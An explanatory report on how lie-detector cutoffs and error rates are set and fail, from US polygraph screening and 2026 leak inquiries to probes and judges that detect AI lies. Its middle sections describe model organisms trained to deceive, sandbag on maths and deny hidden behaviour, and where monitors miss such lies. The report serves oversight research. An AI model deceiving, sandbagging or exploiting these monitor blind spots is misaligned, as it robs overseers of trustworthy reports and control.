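Setting a strict cutoff by assuming that honest scores follow a bell curve can fail badly, because the cutoff depends on the few highest honest scores, where the curve is least likely to fit. An evaluator with little data might use this method and, for a target false-alarm rate of 1%, put the cutoff 2.33 standard deviations above the average honest score. If 2% of honest replies are fiction and score three standard deviations higher than the rest, the actual rate is 1.8%. With a target of 0.1%, the same method gives 0.7%. Setting the cutoff from the sorted honest scores avoids this error, as long as the sample includes fiction in its usual proportion.

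### When the scores move

A cutoff chosen this way is reliable only for cases like those in the sample. Suppose every score, for lies and truths alike, rises by half a standard deviation, perhaps because users start writing longer prompts. A cutoff originally set for a 1% false-alarm rate was 2.33 standard deviations above the average truth, but is now only 1.83 above it, so 3.4% of truths exceed it. The distance between lies and truths hasn't changed, so d′ and the AUC stay the same.

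| Intended false-alarm rate | Rate after the rise | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 2.2 times |
| 1% | 3.4% | 3.4 times |
| 0.1% | 0.48% | 4.8 times |
| 0.01% | 0.064% | 6.4 times |

If all scores rise by half a standard deviation, the false-alarm rate increases by the largest proportion at strict cutoffs. The hit rate also rises, from 80% to 91% for the detector in the earlier table, so anyone who tracked only the lies caught would think the detector had improved. If the scores fell by half a standard deviation instead, the false-alarm rate would drop to 0.24% and the hit rate to 63%.

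When lies are rare, a user can notice such a shift from the alarm rate, without labelling any transcripts. A company that checks 10,000 transcripts a day at a 1% cutoff expects about 100 alarms, give or take 10. After the rise, it would get about 340. More lying could also raise the count, but if there is normally one lie a day, it would take around 300 extra lies to produce this many alarms. Reading a few dozen of the newly flagged transcripts would show which explanation is right.

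Polygraph interpreters are an older example of how the same cutoff can produce different error rates depending on who applies it. In a 1981 experiment by Szucko and Kleinmuntz that the National Research Council describes, six interpreters at the same nominal cutoff would have had false-alarm rates from 0.27 to 0.76. Those rates are 1.3 standard deviations apart on the z scale, more than twice the shift in the table.

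Some of that range is probably due to chance, since only 15 of the charts came from innocent people. If six interpreters all had a true rate of 0.50 and erred independently, their highest and lowest measured rates would typically differ by about 0.33. The actual gap of 0.49 is larger, and the Council adds that other cutoffs would also have produced substantial differences.

The natural remedy is to give each interpreter a personal cutoff based on charts from people known to be innocent, but this takes far more than 15 charts per interpreter. Even if the cutoff were above the ratings of all 15, we could claim only that the interpreter's false-alarm rate is at most 18%.

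Even if the interpreter's cutoff were fixed, the examination could still vary. Examiners told the Council that they could influence how strongly a person reacts, and they typically give little weight to charts recorded in circumstances friendly to the person tested.

Software has the same problem when developers set a cutoff on one kind of text and users apply it to another. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) examined detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a language model's safety rules. The researchers set each cutoff to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from a curated collection. One detector on Llama 2 also flagged close to 5% of other prompts from that collection. On messages from real users, a probe and two other detectors flagged more than 5% in all four models tested, and another detector did so in three. With 200 prompts, the true rate would vary by chance with a standard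 deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. But the paper attributes the gap to the kind of prompt, not the sample size, because the curated prompts got lower scores than real ones. Cutoffs set on one collection of real messages worked better on another, though not perfectly.

### Four detectors, 31 prompted models and 13 trained ones

In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, compared four detectors of AI lies. Theirs is the broadest test of whether such detectors hold up on new cases.

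- The chain-of-thought judge is a language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, that reads the whole transcript, including the other model's written reasoning but not any instructions to lie. It rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counts as "lie".
- The Apollo probe is a classifier trained on a model's activations as it repeats simple facts, sometimes under instructions to be honest and sometimes under instructions to deceive. Its score for a reply is the average over the reply's tokens.
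- The Did-You-Lie probe, which was new, follows each reply with the question "did you lie in the last message?" It ignores whether the answer is yes or no and classifies the activations at that point.
- The unrelated-questions classifier follows the reply with 50 yes-or-no questions on other subjects, and looks for a pattern in how strongly the model leans towards "yes" on each.

The researchers picked the judge's cutoff by hand. For the other three detectors, they set the cutoff so that it flagged 1% of a model's replies to Alpaca, a collection of ordinary requests.

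In the first part of the study, prompts led 31 openly available models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, to lie. Cooney and colleagues used trivia questions that each model could answer correctly under a neutral prompt, and paired them with 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged. The test set had about 5,000 replies.

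All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations from 0.41 to 0.71 between balanced accuracy and a general index of capability. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.98 or 0.99 on several of the most capable models but close to chance on Llama 3.3 70B (0.53) and Gemma 2 9B (0.52), presumably because those two don't write out their reasoning.

In the second part, the lies came from training. The researchers built 13 model organisms from two closely related Qwen models. One made up academic citations, another deliberately did badly on maths questions in English, and all of them denied their behaviour when asked. The researchers kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth. They also checked that the models' beliefs affected their behaviour on new tasks. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of disguised maths questions,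 and the gender models acted on their hidden belief about the user's gender in 60% of new cases for one Qwen version and 78% for the other.

The evaluators then asked each organism about its hidden behaviour, along with similar questions it had no reason to lie about, such as whether it knew the user's age. For each organism, they separately trained the three detectors that don't read the reasoning. Performance was still much worse than on prompted lies by the same underlying models.

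| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUC, prompted | AUC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

These figures are medians. The judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the organisms, but it had an advantage because it could see the same reasoning that the researchers used to select the lies.

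### Lost evidence or a misplaced cutoff

Balanced accuracy can fall because the detector no longer separates lies from truths, or because its cutoff is in the wrong place even though it separates them as well as before. In the invented example below, a detector starts with a d′ of 2.07 and the best possible cutoff. The example shows two different ways its balanced accuracy could then fall to 0.60 on new cases.

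| What changed | Balanced accuracy, original cutoff | AUC on new cases | Balanced accuracy, refitted cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores rose by 1.9 standard deviations | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Lies' scores fell towards those of truths | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

In the top row, the AUC is unchanged and a new cutoff restores the lost accuracy, whereas in the bottom row the AUC has dropped and a new cutoff barely helps. The evaluator calculates the AUC on the new cases, chooses a new cutoff using half of them, and measures accuracy on the other half. Choosing and testing the cutoff on the same cases would overstate the detector's accuracy.

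In the UK study, this check shows that discriminability did fall, since all three AUCs dropped, but that this doesn't explain the whole drop in balanced accuracy. Under the equal-variance model, the Apollo probe's AUC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of 0.68 with the best cutoff. It scored 0.52, so roughly half of its fall from 0.85 comes from the cutoff. The Did-You-Lie probe's 0.65 is close to the best it could do. The unrelated-questions classifier scored 0.50, while its AUC of 0.62 allows about 0.59.

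The Did-You-Lie probe therefore looks much better than the Apollo probe on balanced accuracy. Cooney and colleagues describe it as retaining the most signal of the three probes, but its median AUC on the trained organisms is the same as the Apollo probe's.

The Apollo probe could have scored low even if its cutoff had not drifted. The researchers set the cutoff for a 1% false-alarm rate, and a cutoff that strict always gives a low balanced accuracy when discriminability is modest. With an AUC of 0.75, a cutoff that produced exactly 1% false alarms would catch about 8.5% of lies, for a balanced accuracy of 0.54, close to the Apollo probe's 0.52. The Did-You-Lie probe's 0.65 would require a false-alarm rate of about 13% or more at that AUC, so its higher score may come from a cutoff that had become too loose.

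These estimates are rough, because they combine medians from different organisms and assume equal variances. A reader who also has the hit rate, which the study charts, can find the false-alarm rate directly:

F = 1 + H − 2 × balanced accuracy

Separate evidence favours the Did-You-Lie probe on at least one kind of lie. When Cooney and colleagues prompted an untrained Qwen model to hide what it knew about the user's gender, the Did-You-Lie probe had an AUC of 0.90 to 0.93, compared with 0.68 for the Apollo probe and 0.65 to 0.70 for the unrelated questions. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions therefore performed poorly whether the researchers prompted this behaviour or trained the model to do it, while the Did-You-Lie probe performed poorly only after training.

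### A cutoff calculated from the wrong units

Cooney and colleagues also found an apparent error in how an earlier evaluation had set its cutoff. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who designed the Apollo probe, had reported in 2025 that it caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney's team could reproduce that figure only by copying the error from the published code. After they corrected it, the hit rate on a set of role-playing scenarios was 73.2%.

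The probe scores a reply by averaging its token scores, so the cutoff should be the score that 1% of honest replies exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the honest replies and set the cutoff at the score that 1% of those tokens exceeded.

Differences in reply length may explain why this made the cutoff too low, though the study doesn't say whether they did. Averages vary less than individual tokens, which would tend to make a cutoff based on tokens too high. But length can have the opposite effect if, for example, 950 of 1,000 honest replies have 200 tokens each and low scores, and the other 50 have four tokens each and high scores. The short replies contribute only 0.1% of all tokens, so the cutoff can fall below all their scores and still flag no more than 1% of tokens. It then flags 5% of replies.

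The size of the error can be estimated from the drop in hit rate from 96% to 73.2%, which is 1.13 standard deviations on the z scale. If the honest replies' scores followed a bell curve with the same spread as the lies' scores, the original cutoff had a false-alarm rate of about 12% instead of 1%. The AUC would not have revealed this error, because it doesn't depend on the cutoff. Cooney and colleagues note that the probe's designers had described the choice of cutoff as unstable, with small changes, such as reading a different layer of the model, greatly changing the hit rate. The falsification probe in AgentDecept was similarly unstable, since lowering its false-alarm rate from 2% to 1% cut the hit rate from 56.8% to 18.9%.

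### The weak hope and the strong hope

How much a drifting cutoff matters depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues call the modest aim of helping auditors catch harmful behaviour the "weak hope". A detector can help with this even if it picks up general misbehaviour instead of lying. The more ambitious "strong hope" requires confident claims about beliefs, such as a probability of at least 95% that the model does not believe it has a certain goal.

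An auditor pursuing the weak hope can rank the transcripts by score and read from the top. This doesn't require an exact cutoff, and an AUC of 0.75 is enough to beat reading at random. An auditor pursuing the strong hope needs to know the error rates, which requires both high discriminability and a cutoff whose error rates hold for the model being audited.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that the weak hope is plausible and the strong hope is well out of reach. Even on prompted lies by GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models they tested, the best detector that didn't read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of only 0.91. Suppose it is right about 91% of lies and 91% of truths, and the auditor starts out thinking the model is equally likely to have the goal or not. If the model denies the goal and the detector raises no alarm, there is a 91% chance that the denial is true. That is short of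 the 95% standard, even before allowing for any loss of accuracy on lies that come from training.

The argument for the strong hope is that the most dangerous models may be those that know their own goals and hide them consistently across many conversations. If so, evidence about what a model believes would be more useful than evidence of a single bad action, which could be a mistake. The argument against it is that auditors mainly want to prevent harmful behaviour, whatever the model believes. A model could also have a harmful goal that it can't report, which even a perfect lie detector would miss.

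### Lies unlike those used in training

Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of lie-detection tests, showed that the problem extends beyond one set of organisms. Cooney and colleagues summarise its result as balanced accuracy near chance in many settings. Three research groups used its data in 2026, and all report the AUC, so their results show whether detectors lose discriminability on new kinds of lies.

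Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on direct falsehoods from another dataset and tested them on four kinds of lie from the collection. The table gives their results for a simple probe on an early layer of Mistral Small 3.1. The probe's cutoff was an estimated probability of 0.5, the default in most software. The last column gives results for a probe trained and tested on the same kind of lie, using activations from a follow-up question.

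| What the model lies about | AUC | Lies caught at the default cutoff | AUC of a probe trained on that kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, for example whether it is human | 0.76 | 91% | 1.00 |
| Knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 8% | 1.00 |
| The answer to a question with harmful uses | 0.64 | 96% | 0.75 |
| Whether it knows how to do something dangerous | 0.14 | 1% | 0.94 |

A hit rate can be misleading by itself, as the third row shows. The probe caught 96% of these lies, but with an AUC of 0.64, the equal-variance model implies that it also flagged about 89% of honest answers. Changing the cutoff would reduce false alarms but could not raise balanced accuracy much above 0.60.

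In the bottom row, the AUC of 0.14 means that a random honest reply scores higher than a random lie 86% of the time, so no single cutoff can make the probe useful. Reversing the scores would give an AUC of 0.86 on this kind of lie but would ruin the probe for lies in the top row, and a user can't know in advance which kind to expect. Moustafa and colleagues note that Liars' Bench reported an AUC of 0.12 for another model on these lies, so the result is not limited to one experiment.

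Moustafa and colleagues interpret the reversal as evidence that the model represents a direct falsehood and a false denial of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways. A simpler possibility is that the probe learned to detect something other than lying. The lies here are denials of knowledge, which may resemble ordinary polite refusals, while in the honest replies the model admits to knowing something dangerous. A probe that responds to alarming content would therefore score the honest replies as more deceptive than the lies, without representing honesty. The high AUCs in the last column show that the activations contain enough information to separate the lies from the honest replies, but a probe trained on one kind of lie can succeed by recognising its typical wording.

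In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried to match each probe to a type of deception. They trained probes on the same facts but varied the instructions, for example to bluff, conceal something or tell a white lie. On ten test sets with Gemma 2 9B, a probe trained on general instructions to be honest or deceptive had an average AUC of 0.689. The best single replacement, chosen on separate cases, raised this to 0.721. Picking the best specialised probe for each test set raised it to 0.797.

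The last figure is too favourable, because the researchers picked each winning probe after seeing all the probes' results on that test set. To check how far the choice would carry over, they split each set in half. The probe that won on one half also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. In a second check, they generated new examples of 16 known types of deception, and the matched probe beat the general one on 12. Matching helps, but by an uncertain amount, and it requires the user to know which type of lie to look for. Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to test a probe on the kind of deception they are worried about instead of on a general benchmark.

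Their examples also show where false alarms come from. One prompt tells the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The general probe wrongly flagged an honest answer, while a probe trained on outright lies did not flag it. Setting a cutoff on ordinary requests leaves out honest replies given under this kind of pressure.

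Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested whether giving auditors more data and model access solves the problem. They trained probes on lies that a system prompt had instructed a model to tell, varying the number of transcripts and how many of the model's layers the probe could read. With the most data and full access, the average AUC was 0.99 on new examples of the same kind of lie but 0.67 on other kinds. Under the equal-variance model, these AUCs imply that the hit rate at 1% false alarms falls from 83% to about 4%, even if the evaluator resets the cutoff perfectly for the new cases.

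More data sometimes hurt performance on other kinds of lies, which held steady up to about 560 transcripts and then declined, while performance on the original kind kept improving. For wrong answers to questions with harmful uses, access to the model's internal layers also lowered the AUC slightly compared with using word probabilities alone. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes were fitting details specific to the instructed lies.

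More varied training data might help even if a larger amount doesn't. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes became unreliable when the writing style changed, but that adding different styles to the training data raised the average AUC on unseen styles to about 0.98. Varying the kinds of lie has been less effective. Cooney and colleagues retrained the Apollo probe on a more varied set of deceptive instructions, and its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Moustafa and colleagues found that a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was not the best training set for any of their four tests. Varied training data therefore seems to help a probe ignore features unrelated to lying, such as style, but there is little evidence yet that it helps a probe detect new kinds of lie.

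An overall AUC can hide a detector's failure on one kind of lie. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.94 for a detector on one Llama model and 0.98 on a larger one. Those figures combine lies that the researchers had instructed the model to tell with lies it told unprompted. The detector separated the instructed lies from honest replies almost perfectly but barely detected the unprompted ones. When two groups of lies are compared with the same set of honest replies, the overall AUC is the average of the two groups' AUCs, weighted by the number of lies in each. An overall AUC of 0.94 could therefore come from an AUC of 1.00 on instructed lies, if they made up 88% of the total, and 0.50 on the unprompted 12%. A detector with those scores would do no better than guessing if it were used to catch unprompted lies.

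### What an evaluation should report

To tell a weak detector from a badly placed cutoff, and to judge whether either result will carry over to new cases, a reader needs the following information:

- **Labels.** What the evaluator counted as a lie, who or what labelled the cases, and an estimate of how many labels are wrong.
- **Lies.** How many there were of each kind and what produced them (instructions, training or the speaker's own choice), with separate results for each kind.
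- **Honest cases.** Where they came from, how many were independent, and how closely they resemble the cases the detector will meet in use.
- **Unit.** Whether a score belongs to a token, a reply, a conversation or a person. The cutoff and both error rates should use the same unit.
- **Cutoff.** Its value, the rule that produced it, the cases used to set it, and whether the evaluator fixed it before seeing the test results.
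- **Errors at that cutoff.** The hit rate and the false-alarm rate, with the counts behind them and a confidence interval for each. Zero alarms in 50 honest cases should appear as "at most 5.8%", not as 0%.
- **Discriminability.** The AUC and the ROC curve, or preferably the scores themselves, so that others can try different cutoffs.
- **Inconclusive results.** How many there were and how the evaluator counted them.
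- **New cases.** Accuracy at the original cutoff and at a refitted one, next to the AUC on the same cases.
- **Predictive value.** The share of alarms that would be right at several plausible base rates.
- **Maintenance.** The versions of the detector and of any model it was tested on, how often someone will recheck the false-alarm rate, and how large a change will lead to a new cutoff.

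## Judging a detector for high-stakes use

Whether a detector's error rates are good enough for the job depends on what it is meant to find, how common that is among the cases tested, which operating point the programme actually uses, and what happens after an alarm or a pass. The US government's screening of its own employees is a good first example because officials and scientists have argued over it for decades.

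### Spies among government employees

US security agencies give polygraph tests to job applicants and to staff who face no accusation. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2012), the Defense Department ran more than 43,000 polygraph examinations in one year, most of them for screening. The agencies are mainly looking for people who pose a serious threat, such as spies and saboteurs, who almost certainly make up far less than 1% of those tested.

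The share of people who fail shows roughly where an agency sets its cutoff. In 2001 the Defense Department reported that 290 of 8,784 people (3.3%) tested on counterintelligence questions had reacted significantly, disclosed substantive information, or both. In April 2002 the New York Times quoted the FBI's director as saying that less than 1% of 700 staff had test results that the bureau could not resolve. The National Research Council interpreted such low figures as signs of a "friendly" threshold. At failure rates this low, a test with an AUC of 0.80 misses most spies.

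One possible reply is that the FBI figure counts people still under suspicion after the bureau followed up their results, and a good follow-up can distinguish spies from nervous colleagues better than a stricter cutoff can. Suppose a test with an AUC of 0.80 flags 15% of honest staff and 56% of spies, and interviews then clear 95% of the flagged honest staff but only half of the flagged spies. The programme ends up suspecting 0.75% of honest staff and catching 28% of spies. Without interviews, a cutoff strict enough to flag only 0.75% of honest staff would catch 11% of spies. The Council found that the agencies don't collect their screening results in a form that could be used to measure accuracy, so nobody knows whether real interviews work this well.

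The FBI spy Robert Hanssen would probably have passed three tests with a lenient threshold, and a threshold strict enough to be likely to catch him would also have flagged some of his honest colleagues. For a 90% chance of flagging him at least once in three independent tests, each test would need a hit rate of 54%. About 35% of his honest colleagues would then also have failed at least once if the AUC were 0.80, or about 12% if it were 0.90, and the charts would not have distinguished him from them. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames did take polygraph tests while he was spying for the Soviet Union, and passed two of them, as The Daily Beast's *Trump DOJ’s Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists* recounts.

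The most dangerous spies may also be the hardest to detect. People can deliberately alter all the reactions a polygraph measures, and the Council found enough research to worry that they can learn to do it well. If training lowered liars' scores by one standard deviation, a cutoff that catches 80% of untrained liars would catch only 44% of trained ones.

A low threshold for suspicion creates a further problem when investigators can't resolve the cases it produces. The Webster Commission, which reviewed FBI security after Hanssen's arrest, noted that the CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. The agency effectively suspended the officers involved, some for years, and morale suffered badly.

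The National Research Council concluded that polygraph screening at the Department of Energy's laboratories forces "an unacceptable choice" between falsely accusing too many loyal employees and missing too many major threats. It judged the polygraph too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on in employee screening. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2021), JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, similarly found that the polygraph does better than chance in inquiries into a specific incident but isn't useful for screening. A commission under John Hamre advised the Energy Department to use the polygraph mainly as an investigative tool and to screen only people with access to the most sensitive secrets. The commission also proposed management and technical changes to make spying at the laboratories harder. The Council welcomed this because such changes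 reduce the damage from spies the polygraph misses.

This conclusion doesn't necessarily hold for other uses. False alarms usually do less harm among job applicants than among employees, but it is less clear what the test should detect. Examiners ask applicants about past conduct, such as drug use, to predict different conduct in the future, such as leaking secrets. The Council found no explicit theory connecting the two kinds of conduct.

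Screening can make more sense in a group with many likely targets. The Council's example is the hundreds of people US forces captured in Afghanistan in late 2001. A sizable share may have belonged to al-Qaeda, and interrogators could ask about details of its training camps that few outsiders knew. If 20% were members and a test with an AUC of 0.85 flagged half of them, 64% of all the people it flagged would be members.

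### Deterrence and admissions

Supporters of polygraph screening can accept these error rates and still defend the practice, because the prospect of a test may deter some people from leaking or spying, and taking one may lead others to admit what they have done. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the examiner asks for an explanation when a screening test produces a significant response, and many people then volunteer damaging information about themselves. The National Research Council accepted that these benefits might justify screening, but treated them as separate from whether the polygraph detects lies.

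Deterrence depends on what people believe about the test. For someone thinking of leaking, the relevant figure is how much leaking would raise their chance of failing, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate (H − F). A person who believes the test catches 90% of leakers and fails 5% of honest staff thinks leaking adds 85 percentage points to the risk. If the real rates are 25% and 3%, leaking adds only 22 points. An agency that wants to deter leaks therefore has a reason not to publish its hit rate.

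Because of that secrecy, security officials may share the exaggerated belief and relax other precautions. The Council was more worried about this than impressed by the value of a false belief as a deterrent. It also expected evidence against the polygraph's accuracy to weaken the deterrent in the long run.

Admissions don't prove that a detector is accurate either. Since the 1970s, psychologists have used versions of the bogus pipeline, a procedure in which a researcher attaches people to an inert machine and tells them it can detect lies. People often admit to more when they believe the machine works. The Council found no evidence that a real polygraph draws out confessions more readily than an inert one. If the two work equally well, the admissions come from the person's belief and the questioning, not from the readings.

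An agency could separate the effect of believing in the machine from the effect of its readings by randomly assigning people to an ordinary interview, an interview with a dummy machine, or one with a real polygraph. Suppose 1,000 interviews of each kind produced 20, 29 and 30 serious admissions. Belief in the machine would then account for nine extra admissions and the readings for at most one, though a difference that small could easily be chance. The agency would also have to check that the admissions were true and concerned the behaviour the programme was meant to detect. An opinion article from Defense One (2025) describes strong applicants who, after hearing that their chart showed an anomaly, volunteered undeclared relationships or casual drug use from decades earlier. Those admissions may matter to an employer, but they don't show that the test would find a spy.

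### The leak inquiries of 2026

In August 2026, US investigators gave polygraph tests to about 50 of the 1,500 to 2,000 members of the Joint Staff, which coordinates military plans and operations. They asked whether staff had given classified information to the press or disclosed that munitions were running low, according to Swan, Entous and Haberman in *Pentagon subjects 50 members of the joint staff to polygraph tests*. ABP Live's *Pentagon Conducts Polygraph Tests On 50 US Military Staff Over Iran War*, citing the New York Times, adds that the tests seemed intended to deter leaks as well as to find their sources.

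Conditions here were better for the polygraph than in routine screening, because examiners could ask about particular disclosures and leaking is probably far more common than spying. Most alarms could still have been false. The Daily Beast repeats an estimate from Psychology Today that polygraphs produce false positives and false negatives in as many as 25% of cases. If both error rates are 25% at the same cutoff, d′ is 1.35 and the AUC is 0.83, which is within the usual range of laboratory results. If one of the 50 was a leaker, such a test would flag about 12 honest people on average. With five leakers, it would flag about four of them and 11 honest colleagues.

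In late October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, the Joint Staff's director of strategy, plans and policy. A Pentagon official then told reporters that Sylvia had failed three polygraph tests and leaked classified information about Iran and the war in Ukraine. Two other Pentagon sources told CBS News that the dismissal was related to the tests but disputed that he had leaked secrets (*Pentagon disclosure about fired general's failed polygraph may have violated privacy laws*). The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that he denied sharing classified information.

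*Fired general admitted to leaking classified Iran and Ukraine info, report says* (Caputo and Novelly, 2026) gave a different account. It described an internal Pentagon report according to which Sylvia had admitted leaking to two reporters. A US official told Caputo and Novelly that Sylvia made the admission on video after failing four tests. CBS News could not verify the report. On 3 November, *Former US general investigated over alleged leaks on Ukraine, Iran* (News, 2026) relayed an Axios story that Sylvia was under federal investigation and faced a possible court-martial.

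If the admission is genuine, it is much stronger evidence than the tests, which may have helped mainly by prompting it. It can't establish the tests' accuracy, for the same reason that confessions make poor labels. An evaluator would need to know how many of the others tested also failed, how many of those were honest, and how many leakers passed. The published accounts give none of these numbers.

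When someone fails several lie detector tests, whether the tests' errors are independent matters more than whether the person failed three or four. If each test has a false-alarm rate of 25% and the errors are independent, an honest person would fail four in a row 0.4% of the time. If fear of a false accusation produced the same reaction every time, the figure could be as high as 25%.

In November, Jordan Fox, the attorney general's chief of staff, told political appointees that the Justice Department knew there was a leaker among them, according to a Daily Beast report citing Bloomberg. Fox gave the leaker 48 hours to confess and said those who did not come forward could face a polygraph. No one had yet taken a test, so a confession before the deadline would be evidence that the threat had worked, but not that the polygraph could have identified the leaker.

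### Accuracy figures for the Pentagon's new tools

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which vets people for US security clearances, is also trying to modernise its polygraph test. According to budget documents reported by Defense News, the Polygraph+ project costs $31 million, including scoring algorithms, thermal cameras and other sensors that don't touch the person. Agency slides from 2021 to 2025 describe AI models that would read emotions and look for "deceptive speech". In July 2026 a Pentagon official said that AI made data analysis standardised and objective.

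DCSA described the project more narrowly after Defense News asked it to respond to critics. In a statement the outlet reported in October 2026, the agency said its active research used no generative AI or large language models and did not analyse facial expressions or voices. It did not address other AI models that look for signs of deception in language, and it declined to give the project's full scope. It is unclear from the statement whether DCSA has abandoned the earlier tools or only placed them outside the project it now calls "Modernizing Polygraph".

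The only accuracy figure that Defense News reports from the slides is a goal of 75% for software that interprets an interviewee's feelings. Detecting feelings is different from detecting lies, and if three-quarters of interviewees were calm, a program that called everyone calm would meet the goal. If one employee in 1,000 was a spy, even a lie detector that correctly classified 75% of liars and 75% of honest people would be right in only about one of every 330 alarms.

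Existing results for language models give little reason to expect the software to catch 75% of lies. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) found that Gemini 1.5 Flash was correct 57.7% of the time at best, though newer or specialised systems might do better. The Pentagon would need to publish tests of its own tools. It would also need to show that a cutoff works on real applicants, because the official said the models were trained mainly on laboratory volunteers.

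Better sensors won't necessarily improve the evidence. In a solicitation described by DefenseScoop, the Pentagon asks for sensors "validated against current CA measures", where CA means credibility assessment. This may only mean that a camera should record the same heart rate as a device attached to the body. That is a reasonable test of a camera, but the psychologist Ewout Meijer told The Intercept (2023) that accurate physiological readings don't translate directly into accurate lie detection.

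If developers instead used polygraph verdicts as the labels, the new device would score higher by repeating the polygraph's mistakes. Suppose the polygraph is right about 75% of liars and 75% of honest people. A device that reproduced all the polygraph's verdicts would score 100% against these labels, while a perfect lie detector would score 75%.

DCSA has also been studying eye movements. Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon’s vetting modernization* reports on tests of EyeDetect, a commercial system that tracks pupils and eye movements while someone answers questions on a screen. Budget documents called the results of one operational test mixed, but the article gives no hit or false-alarm rates. The agency then commissioned Oak Ridge National Laboratory to write a new scoring algorithm, and later research moved to field trials with a different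 population. The new algorithm needs its own evaluation because the commercial version's error rates and cutoff may not apply to it.

If examiners see an AI score before they form their own opinion, they may follow it even when other evidence disagrees, a tendency called automation bias. Their verdict then provides little independent check on the software's errors. An evaluator can measure this effect by randomly hiding the score from some examiners and comparing their hit and false-alarm rates with those of examiners who saw it.

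### Legal limits

The US Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 prevents most private employers from requiring or requesting lie detector tests, including voice stress analysers and similar devices. The Act exempts federal, state and local governments, so it doesn't stop the programmes described above. A private employer investigating a theft or similar loss may ask an employee to take a polygraph if the employee had access to the property and the employer has a reasonable suspicion. The employer can't then dismiss that person solely for failing the test.

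States can set stricter rules. Massachusetts bars employers from asking staff or applicants to take a lie detector test, except for tests that police use in criminal investigations. Rules for public employees vary by state.

Evidence rules also limit how polygraph results can be used. In 1998 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on polygraph evidence in military courts, saying there was "simply no consensus" on its reliability. A court-martial of Sylvia would therefore have to rely on other evidence, such as the reported admission. Lawyers who spoke to CBS News disagreed about whether the official who disclosed Sylvia's test results had broken the Privacy Act, which restricts the release of personal records held by federal agencies.

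The EU AI Act classes AI polygraphs and similar tools as high-risk when police or border, migration and asylum authorities use them, where other laws allow that use. The Act requires human oversight and a declaration of accuracy for these systems, among other duties. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed these duties until 2 December 2027. The Act doesn't prescribe one accuracy measure, so a supplier could declare an AUC that reveals little about errors at the cutoff in use.

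Since February 2025 the Act has also banned AI systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data, such as faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes fall outside the Act. An EU version of the Pentagon's screening programme could therefore be exempt from both the ban and the high-risk rules.

### Three uses for detectors of AI lies

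AI developers could use a lie detector to monitor a model's conversations, to support a claim that the model is safe to release, or to help train it. A detector might suit monitoring but fail badly in the other two uses, because its errors have different consequences in each.

| | Monitoring traffic | Supporting a release | Giving a training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target** | Lies in individual conversations | A hidden goal or other dangerous deception | Lies among the model's answers in training |
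| **Base rate** | Usually low; a random sample can put a limit on it | Unknown | Changes as the model learns |
| **After an alarm** | Someone reads the transcript | The developer investigates or delays release | The answer gets a lower reward or closer review |
| **After a pass** | Nothing happens | The developer cites the result as evidence of safety | The answer keeps its reward |
| **Error to watch most closely** | False alarms that overwhelm reviewers | A deceptive model that passes | A type of lie that the detector keeps missing |

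In monitoring, reviewers can tolerate many false alarms if reading a transcript takes little time. They can also tolerate a low hit rate if they mainly want to find out whether the model lies habitually. A detector with a hit rate of 29%, the company's rate at its strict cutoff, has a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten lies if its misses are independent. But one probe caught only 1% of false denials of dangerous knowledge, and at that rate the chance falls to about 10%. Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts gives reviewers some chance of finding lies that the detector consistently misses.

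The tolerable false-alarm rate is much lower if software blocks conversations without human review. At a rate of 1%, it would block nearly 10,000 honest conversations in every million. A developer who switches from reviewing alarms to acting on them automatically should therefore choose the cutoff again.

A pass is the most important result for a release decision. Suppose a developer starts with a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal. With an AUC of 0.75, the median for two of the probes on model organisms in the UK AI Security Institute's study, both error rates are about 32% at the balanced cutoff. A pass would lower the chance to about 5%. For a pass to lower it to 1%, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 10% would need a hit rate of about 92%. With an AUC of 0.75, a cutoff that caught 92% of deceptive models would also flag 67% of honest ones, and a pass would still leave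 a chance of almost 3%.

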